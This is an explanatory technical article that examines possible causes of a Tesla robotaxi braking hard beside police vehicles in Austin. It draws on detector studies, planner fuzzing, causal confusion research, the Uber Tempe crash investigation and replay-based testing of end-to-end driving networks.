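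Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 police vehicles at the roadside, and the car needs to brake hard for 20 of them, for example because an officer is about to step into the lane. The software gives each police vehicle a danger score from 0 to 1, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary braking but makes the car more likely to miss a real danger.

| Threshold | Needed brakings (of 20) | Missed | Unneeded brakings (of 980) |
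|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 prevents 93 unnecessary braking events but adds seven cases in which the cars fail to brake when they should.

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with an unneeded braking. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the lowest threshold is best, with a weighted total of 198 (1 × 100 + 98), against 329 for the middle threshold and 805 for the highest. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the middle threshold is best, with a total of 59, against 108 for the lowest and 85 for the highest.

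At the lowest threshold, only 19 of the 117 brakings are needed. A developer might still choose that setting, and a braking like the ones in Austin would then be an expected side effect rather than a malfunction.

One way to ease the trade-off is to improve the scores so that those for dangerous and harmless encounters overlap less. Another is to slow gently when the danger is uncertain and brake hard only when it is likely. Slowing from 35 to 25 mph at 1.5 m/s² takes about three seconds and 40 metres. It cuts the car's braking distance by about half, because that distance depends on the square of the speed, and it gives the driver behind time to react. Such gentle slowing is close to what Electrek's writer wanted from the taxi.

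### Detection disturbed by flashing lights

Flashing lights can also spoil the camera image. Feldman and colleagues studied whether this effect, which they named PaniCar, might help explain the Autopilot crashes. They tested object detectors, networks that mark the objects in an image and give each a confidence score from 0 to 1. Driving software generally ignores detections that score below a threshold.

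In the main experiment, the researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the next 15. They then split the video into frames and ran four widely used detectors on them: YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet.

The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but with them on it fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4 in YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In a second recording from the Tesla, SSD's confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with them on. A driving system would almost certainly discard a detection at 0.03.

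There is good evidence that the emergency lights caused the swings in the detectors' scores. In dashcam video, all four detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lights measured. The effect also appeared with six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone.

The size of the effect depended on the lights. With one set, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in 90% of frames at a strict confidence threshold of 0.9, but with another, the detector's confidence score for the car was below 0.4 in 20% of frames.

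Driving software often adds a tracker to link detections from one frame to the next. The researchers tried three trackers, and none made up for the lost detections.

They also proposed a remedy that removes flare from the image and uses a detector retrained on night-time pictures with artificial emergency lights added. It raised Faster R-CNN's average confidence on real videos from 0.63 to 0.81, and retraining alone raised it to 0.80. Retraining may have helped partly because ordinary training data has few night-time scenes with active emergency lights. The researchers found none in a well-known set of 100,000 driving images.

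The study is useful evidence about cameras and detectors in general, but limited evidence about why a Tesla behaves as it does. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detectors and say their findings may not apply to them. They also had no access to footage or reports from the Autopilot crashes. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights in some circumstances. Tesla replied only that its scheme for rewarding bug reports did not cover "adversarial modifications to the environment".

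The time of day is another problem for this explanation in Austin. The researchers also filmed a car with its lights on ten times as daylight faded. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.59 in full darkness and 0.95 in bright daylight, when the lights hardly disturbed it. They used a phone, so the test doesn't establish how a Tesla's camera behaves in daylight, but all four detectors followed the same pattern.

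The Austin incident happened in the afternoon or later, and the sun sets there at about 8:30 p.m. in late June. PaniCar is therefore an unlikely cause unless the taxi was driving in the evening. The video shows whether it was light.

The effect could also cause braking only indirectly, because a car whose software stops detecting a police vehicle is more likely to hit it than to brake for it. For instance, if glare shifted the estimated position of a parked car by 20 centimetres towards the lane in a tenth of a second, the car would seem to be moving at 2 metres a second. If it were parked four metres from the lane, it would seem to be two seconds from entering it, and the taxi might brake. This is a conjecture, because Feldman and colleagues measured confidence, not position.

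A detector can also report an object that isn't there, which leads to braking much more directly. Engadget, citing TechCrunch, reports that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury to people testing automated cars, and that "phantom debris" was often the reason. Feldman and colleagues measured how well detectors found a real car, but not whether flare made them report cars that weren't there.

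To test this explanation, engineers would look for scores or positions that changed in time with the flashes. End-to-end software may not produce such scores, but engineers could still replay the drive with the lights held steady and see whether the taxi brakes.

### A false prediction that something will enter the lane

The software may have detected the police vehicles correctly but wrongly predicted that one of them, or a person nearby, was about to move into the road. Watching for such movement is reasonable, since police cars can pull out suddenly and officers get out and walk around.

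This explanation fits the uneven pattern in Austin better than a simple reaction to lights does. The taxi first braked for a vehicle that was blocking a side intersection and could have driven straight into the taxi's path. It braked again for a vehicle in a parking lot, behind a curb. A human would see the curb as a barrier, but the software may not have given it much weight. The vehicles that the taxi ignored may have been farther back or facing away from the road.

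An autonomous taxi may brake because its software predicts that a police car, or a person near it, will move into the taxi's lane. In modular software, the log would contain this prediction as a path that crosses the taxi's lane or a high probability of pulling out. If the software isn't modular, engineers could reconstruct the scene, turn the police car around or remove any people near it, and see whether the braking stops.

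### Planners that stop for harmless roadside objects

Even when objects are detected accurately, the software that plans a car's path can be too cautious. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They first defined conditions under which a car has no reason to stop. One was that every stationary object is outside the lane and no moving object is heading towards the lane. Their program, PlanFuzz, then moved boxes, bicycles, people and vehicles around within those conditions until the planner stopped the car anyway. PlanFuzz gave the planner the exact position of every object, so detection errors couldn't have caused the stops.

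PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could prevent it from ever changing lanes, and one caused an emergency stop.

The simplest flaw, in Apollo, comes down to subtraction. The software kept 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object beside the lane. In a narrow urban lane 2.7 metres wide, with a box just outside each edge, that leaves

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

for a car that Apollo assumed to be 2.11 metres wide. Apollo therefore treated an empty lane as blocked. Autoware used an even wider margin of 1.2 metres. In a simulation, it stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes that were well off the road, and it was still there half an hour later.

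Other flaws in Apollo came from misjudging what people and vehicles were about to do. At a junction with stop signs, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it. It counted any vehicle or bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, so it could wait forever for parked bicycles. It also stopped for a pedestrian standing near a crossing and for one who was already leaving it.

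One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The others were margins or rules that the developers had made too cautious, and Wan and colleagues warn that loosening them might make the car less safe. They suggest adjusting the margins to circumstances, for example by keeping a smaller distance at low speed.

Some accounts overstate the results. A news release from UC Irvine (2022) says the researchers tested "the reactions of driverless cars" on a real course. In the paper, a person drove the car past a box and a trash can to collect sensor data, and the researchers then ran Autoware on the recordings, which produced a decision to stop in every frame. Engadget, apparently referring to the same work, writes that automated cars "often" make such stops, but the study looked for flaws and did not measure how often the stops occur on the road.

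The Austin taxi probably didn't have exactly these flaws. A margin of about a metre wouldn't extend far into a parking lot, and the Apollo and Autoware planners used hand-written rules, while Tesla's software relies at least partly on neural networks. But the taxi could have made a similar kind of mistake, treating a parked police car as one about to pull out, just as a planner might treat a parked bicycle as waiting traffic.

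An overly wide margin would also make a car brake for any object the same distance from the lane. If the taxi still brakes in a replay with a delivery van in place of the police car, the braking may not have depended on the vehicle being a police car.

### A learned link between police vehicles and slowing

Human drivers often slow down when they see a police car, whether or not its lights are on. Some are worried about their speed, and in the US "move over" laws require drivers to change lanes or slow down for stopped emergency vehicles with flashing lights. The training data for a network that imitates human drivers would include many examples of both kinds of slowing, and the network could learn to slow in response to a police car's markings and light bar.

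Driving software may have learned to brake near police vehicles by imitating human drivers, but no published evidence establishes this for Tesla's software or any other company's. The conjecture is plausible because networks trained by imitation can learn to respond to something that merely accompanies the real reason for an action, a problem researchers call causal confusion.

If the taxi is simply copying human drivers, it should slow for police vehicles with their lights off but not for other parked cars, and it should slow roughly as much as people do. Most people who notice a police car ease off the accelerator or brake lightly, so two near-stops in a short stretch are some evidence against simple copying. Either the software exaggerated the habit or another factor contributed to the braking.

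Engineers could replay the encounter in two altered versions to test whether the taxi brakes because of the police car's appearance or because of flashing lights. In the first, the police car keeps its markings but has its lights off. In the second, an ordinary car has the flashing lights. If the taxi brakes only in the first version, the cause is probably the police car's appearance.

### A separate emergency-braking system

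Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is about to happen. An automated car may have a similar system that works independently of the driving policy. If so, that system may have stopped the car while the policy planned to drive on normally.

Mobileye, a company owned by Intel, described one such arrangement to The Drive. Two parts of its system, Primary and Fallback, each work out a route. A third, the Guardian, checks whether the Primary's route is safe and feasible. If it isn't, the system considers the Fallback's route. It is not publicly known whether Tesla's robotaxis have a comparable check.

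Emergency braking tends to be sudden and strong, which matches the description of the Austin event. But it normally activates only when something appears to be on a collision course, and nothing was in the taxi's path. This explanation would therefore also require a false detection or prediction, but in a different system.

If the log records each system's commands separately, engineers should be able to tell quickly whether a system other than the policy caused the braking. If so, the log would show the policy commanding a steady speed at the same moment as the other system commanded the brakes.

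### A command from a person

The safety monitor may have stopped the taxi, as a monitor did for the delivery truck later that week. Aregay reports in *First Safety-Critical Tesla Robotaxi Intervention Captured on Video* that the monitor in the truck incident used the touchscreen. A tap on a screen is easy to miss in video taken from another vehicle.

In its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, Tesla tells police and firefighters to assume that a robotaxi is in Autonomous Mode unless its hazard lights are flashing rapidly. Rapid flashing in the Austin video would be a strong clue that a human had taken control, although Tesla may have introduced the signal after June 2025. The absence of rapid flashing would prove little, because the monitor might be able to stop the car without taking it out of Autonomous Mode.

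A remote worker could also have intervened, and remote help sometimes makes things worse. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car requested remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come out. One of Waymo's school-bus cases also involved a remote worker.

If a person triggered the braking, the uneven pattern is easy to explain, since nobody would expect the monitor to react identically to four police vehicles. It is harder to explain why anyone would stop for two that were off the road. It makes sense to check the log of button presses and remote messages first, because that would immediately show whether a person was responsible.

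### A hardware or routing fault

A car may also brake because something has failed. Engadget reports that Zoox contractors told TechCrunch the company's software sometimes shut down and caused a sudden stop. It also reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road.

Failures like these stop a car wherever it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the Austin taxi spent a fifth of the filmed drive beside police vehicles. The chance that two unrelated faults would both occur there would be 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. People notice coincidences more than uneventful drives, but braking twice beside police vehicles still makes a random fault less likely. The taxi also passed the third police vehicle at normal speed after braking for the second, and a car whose computer had just shut down would be unlikely to recover so soon.

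A routing problem could explain the braking at the side intersection. If the route called for a turn there, the taxi would have slowed for it, then continued past because a police vehicle was in the way. Its navigation system might then have chosen a turn into the parking lot further along. This too is a guess, and no report mentions a turn signal, but investigators could confirm it or rule it out from the log of the planned route or the record of any rider request to pull over.

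### Telling the causes apart

Based on the public evidence, the most likely causes are a false prediction and an overly broad response to emergency lights. Either could make the taxi brake suddenly beside a police vehicle that wasn't in its way, and a false prediction would also explain why it didn't react to some police vehicles. Glare is less likely if the incident happened in daylight. A random fault fits poorly with the location of the braking and the taxi's quick recovery. The evidence isn't strong enough to rule out any of these causes.

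An investigator could use the log to check in an afternoon whether human commands, routing, faults or separate braking systems caused the braking. The other possible causes are all in the driving software, and testing most of them would require a replay.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Overly broad response to emergency lights | Braking when the lights are on, even if the vehicle is off the road | Replay with the lights switched off |
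| Detection disturbed by flashing lights | Scores or positions that change with the flashes, mostly in the dark | Detector outputs; replay with the lights held steady |
| False prediction | Braking for vehicles or people that look ready to enter the lane | Predicted paths; replay with the vehicle facing away |
| Safety margin too wide | Braking for any object equally close to the lane | Replay with a van in place of the police car |
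| Learned link with police vehicles | Slowing even when the lights are off | Replay with police markings removed and the lights unchanged |
| Separate emergency-braking system | Sudden braking that the driving policy did not command | Time-stamped commands from each system |
| Safety monitor, rider or remote worker | A stop that follows a button press or message | Records from the touchscreen, the app and remote staff |
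| Hardware fault | Braking unrelated to the surroundings | Fault codes; no braking in a replay on sound hardware |
| Routing fault | Slowing for a turn or a stop on the planned route | The route record; turn signals in the video |

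## Why logs of learned driving software may not show the cause

Several of the tests for telling the causes apart depend on readable steps in the log, such as the path that the software predicted for a police car. Logs of older driving software contained such steps. The best public example comes from a fatal crash in 2018, where investigators could follow from the log, second by second, how the car failed to brake. If a single neural network drives the car, the log may contain no such steps.

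### A crash whose log showed the cause

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Its operator was supposed to be watching the road but was streaming a television show on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigates accidents and recommends changes. Uber gave it the car's data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Uber and Volvo each had an employee in the group that examined the software, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The investigators worked out how the software had classified Herzberg and where it had expected her to go:

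| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
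| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along its lane.

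At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around Herzberg. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before any emergency braking, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² could not prevent a collision. Uber had designed the software to sound a warning and slow the car gradually in that situation, rather than brake fully. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

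The delay alone didn't cause the collision, because the car was already too close to Herzberg to stop when the delay began. By the speeds in the log, she was about 22 metres away, and a car braking at 7 m/s² from 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop. The car could have stopped in time if bad predictions hadn't kept it from braking earlier. Even so, it might have hit her much more slowly without the delay and the rule against full braking.

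Uber had added the delay to prevent unneeded braking, and told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It also had reason to worry about sudden stops, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the Uber from behind.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Engineers could check Uber's claim by running the new version on the recorded data.

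The timeline doesn't show why the classification kept changing. Engineers could fix the prediction without knowing why, because the software should have kept a moving object's history however it classified the object.

### What is missing when one network drives

In an October 2025 talk, transcribed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy said that a single large neural network now drives Tesla's cars. It takes in video, the route, the car's speed and other data, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. The software no longer has a separate step for detecting vehicles or road boundaries. He said Tesla's software had worked this way for "the last few years", so the software in the taxi on East Oltorf Street probably did too.

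A basic log from such a car would contain the inputs and the commands. It might show the car travelling at 35 mph with a police car in view while the network commands a steady speed. A few frames later, the picture has barely changed, but the network commands braking at 5.4 m/s². The log may have no entry that reads "unknown object" or "in the car's lane", because the network doesn't have to produce one before it brakes. Engineers also won't find a written rule like the one that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

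The behaviour of learned driving software comes from its network's weights. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that the chipmaker Nvidia has released to researchers, has 10 billion of them, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. Engineers could save every number that such a network computes and repeat the calculation exactly, but they would still struggle to say why it braked. If a braking command of 5.4 m/s² were the sum of 1,000 equal contributions from inside the network, removing any one of them would reduce the braking by only 0.0054 m/s², or 0.1%. Real networks are even harder to analyse because the contributions depend on one another.

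Elluswamy said Tesla used to build modular software because it was "so much easier to debug". Tesla switched partly because engineers find it hard to write down how people want a car to drive. For example, braking early for an obstacle is smooth but slow, braking late is uncomfortable, and the right balance changes with the situation. He also argued that modular software can lose important information between perception and planning.

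The Tempe crash supports that last argument. Uber's software measured Herzberg's position several times, then discarded those measurements before predicting her path. The fault was easy to find because the software was divided into stages, but that division also made the fault possible.

### Three meanings of "cause"

People who ask why a car braked may be asking what in the scene triggered the braking, what training data led the network to respond that way, or what company decision led to the software being deployed. An investigator can answer one of these questions and still know little about the other two.

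Suppose a replay shows that a police car's flashing lights triggered the Austin braking. Engineers then find that human drivers slowed down in nearly every training clip with flashing lights beside the road, which would explain why the network responds to the lights. They also find that the company's tests before release included no police cars in parking lots. All three findings could be true of the same braking, and each suggests a different repair: changing the network's response, adding new training clips or improving the release tests.

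The car's log can help identify only what triggered the braking. The training data may be ambiguous even after engineers have found the relevant clips. *CausalDrive* (2026) notes that a recording of human driving mixes the driver's intended route and driving style, and that different combinations can produce similar paths. A driver who slows beside a police car may be cautious or about to turn. The paper proposes training a network to learn route and style separately.

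Investigators need documents and interviews to learn about company decisions. In the Tempe case, the NTSB found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture and had not properly managed the risks of its software's known limitations. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. It had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off when Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible, partly because the radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

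### Causal confusion

A network would show causal confusion if it learned to brake for police cars by copying drivers who slowed down for other reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns from images of the road and the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions accurately in training, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

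Training might not expose the mistake because the wrong rule can still be right in almost every frame. For example, a driver might brake for 30 consecutive frames of a 1,000-frame video, with the light coming on one frame after the braking starts and going off one frame after it ends. The rule "brake if the light is on" would then be wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends, so its accuracy would be 99.8%.

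The rule is useless on the road because the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a car that waits for the light never starts braking. More relevant to Austin, if something else starts the braking, the light comes on and the rule keeps the car braking. A network that has learned such a rule could turn a brief error into a near-stop, though nobody has shown that this happened to the taxi.

De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard light only as an illustration. Their experiments used two simple control tasks, with a car on a hill and a hopping robot, and three Atari games. They trained networks to copy an expert and gave some of them an extra input that revealed the previous action, which in the games was a number in the corner of the screen. The networks with the extra input either needed many more examples to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, they were better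 at predicting the expert's moves on examples held back from training, but worse at playing the game.

The paper's evidence on driving comes from an earlier study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only some of the networks received their car's recent positions as input.

| Measure | With the car's history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
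| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The networks with the history predicted recorded driving better but drove worse. Collision counts varied so much between runs that the difference in collisions is weak evidence on its own. But the networks with the history also did worse on the other two driving measures, and de Haan and colleagues cite other driving studies in which adding history hurt performance.

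Tesla's network also receives information about the car's past. In his talk, Elluswamy gave the example of a network that takes in 30 seconds of video and data on the car's motion, about two billion tokens (small units of data) in total. The network reduces these to two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. He said Tesla did not want it to learn "spurious correlations" between the input and the output. The company tries to prevent this by selecting varied and unusual examples from its fleet's driving.

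Something that isn't in the images can also create a misleading link. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the dashboard light as such a case, with a road hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light. Police cars could create a similar link, because a crash both brings police to a street and makes drivers slow down. If the crash is out of the camera's view in many training clips, a network may link the slowing to the police cars, then brake for a police car in a parking lot when the road is clear.

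### Attempts to fix it

De Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They trained one network to act under many different assumptions about which inputs mattered, by hiding a random selection of inputs each time. They then let it act under different assumptions and favoured those under which it scored well. Thirty inputs can be combined in about a billion ways (2³⁰), so the method estimates how useful each input is instead of trying every combination.

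The method identified the right inputs within tens of trial runs on the two control tasks, and it improved the scores in all three games. The researchers cautioned that they had tested it only in fairly simple artificial settings. Trial runs are harmless in Pong, but a developer of driving software would need a realistic simulator to run them safely.

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge and lists some of the other approaches that later researchers have tried. ChauffeurNet, an early Waymo system, randomly removes the car's past motion during training so that the network can't rely on it. When de Haan and colleagues tried this kind of remedy on their three games, it helped in only one. RAD, a newer system, lets the network practise in reconstructed 3D scenes and rewards it for good driving. This addresses the problem more directly,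 because a network that waits for its own brake light to come on before braking will crash in the simulator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked, and *CausalVAD* (2026) tries to remove misleading links from end-to-end driving networks.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open problem in end-to-end driving. Some developers have added language models to help the software interpret complicated scenes, and scores have improved. According to the paper, standard driving scores can't show whether the improvement comes from better causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language.

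### How much of a black box it is

Critics call end-to-end software a black box because outsiders, and often its developers, can't see how it reaches a decision. Waymo made this criticism in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios, which interviewed him, noted in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the argument also suits Waymo commercially, since stricter standards would favour the company with the longest record.

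Tesla's software is partly open to inspection. Elluswamy said engineers can prompt the driving network to output a 3D map of occupied space, as well as objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries. They can also ask it in plain language why it made a decision, though its answers may not be reliable. He added that the control commands are the only outputs that matter in the car and that "everything else is auxiliary". He didn't say which of the other outputs, if any, a robotaxi saves while it drives.

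Waymo's software is also end-to-end in the sense that Waymo can train all its parts together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a list of objects. The second, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. The third uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Even when the parts are trained together, Waymo can still read the object list.

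Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has said that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, not how they structure it, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The article suggests that the differences between Waymo and Tesla are smaller than either company wants to admit. Waymo's structure still helps investigators, because engineers can test one part at a time, for example by checking whether the object list includes everything in a scene.

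Less is public about Wayve, a British developer that also trains a single model for the whole driving task. Norihiko Shirouzu reported for Reuters that Wayve's software produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. Wayve's diagram of the software includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI couldn't find details of what that sub-system does. When it announced Wayve's latest funding, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan referred only to a "safety-by-design architecture".

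Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Alpamayo as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). He also said it reasons about the action it is about to take, so its log could include written reasons as well as commands.

### Separate safety checks

Some companies add software that checks the network's plans. Waymo's software compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break them or risk a collision. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that Nvidia runs conventional safety software in parallel with the learned driving system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

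If a check like this stopped a car, the log could record which limit the planned path would have broken. That record would be almost as easy to read as the Tempe timeline. However, Waymo's check itself uses AI, so engineers might have to explain why it classified a harmless path as dangerous.

These checks are less likely to prevent unneeded braking by the network. They mainly exist to block dangerous paths, and a car that brakes with a clear lane ahead isn't about to hit anything. A check may well allow the braking unless it counts a car behind as a hazard.

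### Correct outputs that don't explain the braking

Even if the Austin taxi's log included an object list that correctly showed a police car parked four metres to the right of the lane, the network could still have braked because of a mistake about the police car, since the braking may not have depended on the list.

In Tesla's design, as Elluswamy described it, the object list and the brake command are separate outputs of the same network. An invented, much smaller network shows how they can come apart. Its early layers reduce the image to two numbers: *d*, the police car's distance from the lane in metres, and *f*, the strength of its flashing lights on a scale from 0 to 1. Its outputs are

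listed distance = *d*

braking = 6 × *f* m/s²

If the police car is 4 metres from the lane (*d* = 4) and the strength of its lights is 0.9 (*f* = 0.9), the list gives the correct distance and the car brakes at 5.4 m/s². If the police car were 40 metres from the lane and its lights looked just as strong, the car would brake just as hard even though the listed distance had changed. In Uber's modular software, by contrast, the planner used the predicted path, so a wrong prediction could lead directly to a wrong plan.

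Waymo's design falls between the two, because its planner receives both information about objects and learned embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training, and they can carry details that the object list leaves out. So even if the object list is correct, the car may have braked in response to something in the embeddings.

The extra outputs are still useful. Elluswamy said they can help the network predict the right commands, presumably because learning to detect objects also improves the layers that the commands depend on. Engineers would have a strong lead if the list of detected objects wrongly put the police car in the taxi's lane, but a correct list would help them much less.

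Outputs that help to choose the path are better evidence of why a car braked. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that proposes several paths and scores each for qualities such as safety and efficiency. An investigator could see from a log of those scores that the car stopped because driving on had scored badly for safety, but not what in the images had lowered the score.

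Engineers can test whether an intermediate output affects braking by overwriting it and checking whether the car still brakes. In modular software, they could replace a predicted path that crosses the lane with one that stays in the parking lot, and the planner would respond to the new path. If Tesla's object list is only a side output, overwriting it would not affect the brakes. Engineers would have to change the images, or the numbers inside the network, and run the network again.

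## Replaying the event and changing one thing at a time

When engineers can't tell from a log why a car braked, they can replay the drive and change one feature of the scene at a time. This works even if a single neural network drives the car, because engineers need only the network's inputs and outputs.

### Getting the software to brake again

Engineers first replay the event without changing anything. They load the version of the software that was in the car, feed it the recorded images, speeds and route with their original timing, and compare its commands with those in the log. Ideally, they decide beforehand what counts as the same braking. In the invented example, where the car brakes at 5.4 m/s², they might count any braking command above 4 m/s² that begins within half a second of the original.

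If the log holds everything the software received, the software should brake at the same moment in the replay. If it doesn't, engineers can compare the logged and replayed commands frame by frame to find the first difference. A mismatch from the start suggests that the images were compressed or that the network's memory of earlier frames is missing. One that appears partway through is more likely to come from a late or skipped frame.

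If the replay matches the driving policy's logged commands throughout and contains no hard braking, the policy didn't command the braking. Engineers should then look at the safety monitor, any separate braking system and the brakes themselves.

### Measuring how often it brakes

After a replay reproduces the braking, engineers repeat it many times with small changes, such as frames that arrive a few milliseconds late or a little extra camera noise. They do this to find out whether the software was bound to brake or only just did, which they can't learn from a single replay. The changes should be no bigger than the differences between two ordinary drives past the same spot.

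Suppose the software brakes in 124 of 200 such replays, or 62%. Braking was the more likely outcome, but the same taxi could have driven past. This variation alone might explain some of the taxi's inconsistency on East Oltorf Street.

Braking that happens rarely is much harder to study. If the software brakes in 1.5% of replays, and switching off the lights cuts this to 0.5%, engineers need about 1,500 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

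### Changing one feature

Engineers then alter one feature and run the 200 replays again, ideally with the same 200 sets of small changes. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Version of the scene | Brakings in 200 replays | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 124 | 62% |
| Emergency lights off | 18 | 9% |
| Police markings removed, lights on | 117 | 58.5% |
| Officer removed | 121 | 60.5% |
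| Police car removed | 4 | 2% |

Switching off the lights lowers the rate by 53 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, since another 200 replays would give slightly different counts. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.078

or about 8 percentage points. The real effect is therefore probably between 45 and 61 points, far too large to put down to chance.

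Removing the markings lowers the rate by only 3.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so these replays give no good evidence that the markings matter. Removing the officer has an even smaller effect. The police car seems to have some effect even with its lights off, because the software brakes in 9% of those replays, compared with 2% when the car is removed.

Engineers who try many edits will find some that seem to have an effect just by chance. If they test 20 features that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. They can guard against this by retesting any promising result with a new set of small changes.

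### Why the result applies to one scene

In this example, the lights were a trigger for the braking, but they don't fully explain it, since the software drove on in 38% of the replays with the lights on. The result also doesn't explain why the network responds to lights, which depends on its training.

The result is even weaker evidence about other streets, because all 200 replays have the same police car, the same distance from the lane and the same sunlight. Running 2,000 replays of each version would shrink the margin of error to about 2.5 points, but only for the same few seconds of road. The lights might make no difference on another street where the police car is farther away or a wall hides it until late.

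To learn about police cars in general, engineers have to repeat the test on recordings from many places. If switching off the lights reduces braking in 34 of 40 recordings, the software probably responds too broadly to lights. If it does so in only three, something else about those scenes also contributes to the braking.

The Austin drive would be a good place to start because the taxi passed four police vehicles in one recording. In a replay, engineers could move the vehicle that the taxi didn't brake for in the first parking lot to the position of the one it braked for in the second. If the taxi then brakes, position probably matters more than any difference between the vehicles.

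### Open-loop replay and closed-loop simulation

A replay of recorded images is *open-loop*, meaning the software's commands don't change the recording. This is fine for finding what started the braking, since the software and the recorded car do the same thing until then.

Once the software's commands differ from what the real taxi did, the recorded images no longer match the car's position. Suppose that with the lights off, the software commands a steady 35 mph where the real taxi braked at 5.4 m/s². After one second, the recorded images come from 2.7 metres behind where the car would be, and after 2.5 seconds, from 17 metres behind.

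The recorded speed is also falling, which could invalidate the test. A network with the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues studied may brake because the car already seems to be braking. It would then still brake with the lights off, only slightly later, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the lights didn't matter. In an open-loop replay, they should therefore count only commands from before the recorded car begins to slow.

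In *closed-loop* simulation, the software's commands move a simulated car, and the simulator generates what the cameras would record from each new position and sends those images back to the software. Engineers can then check whether the taxi would have slowed almost to a stop or braked only briefly and lightly, and whether it would still have braked for the last police vehicle if it hadn't braked for an earlier one.

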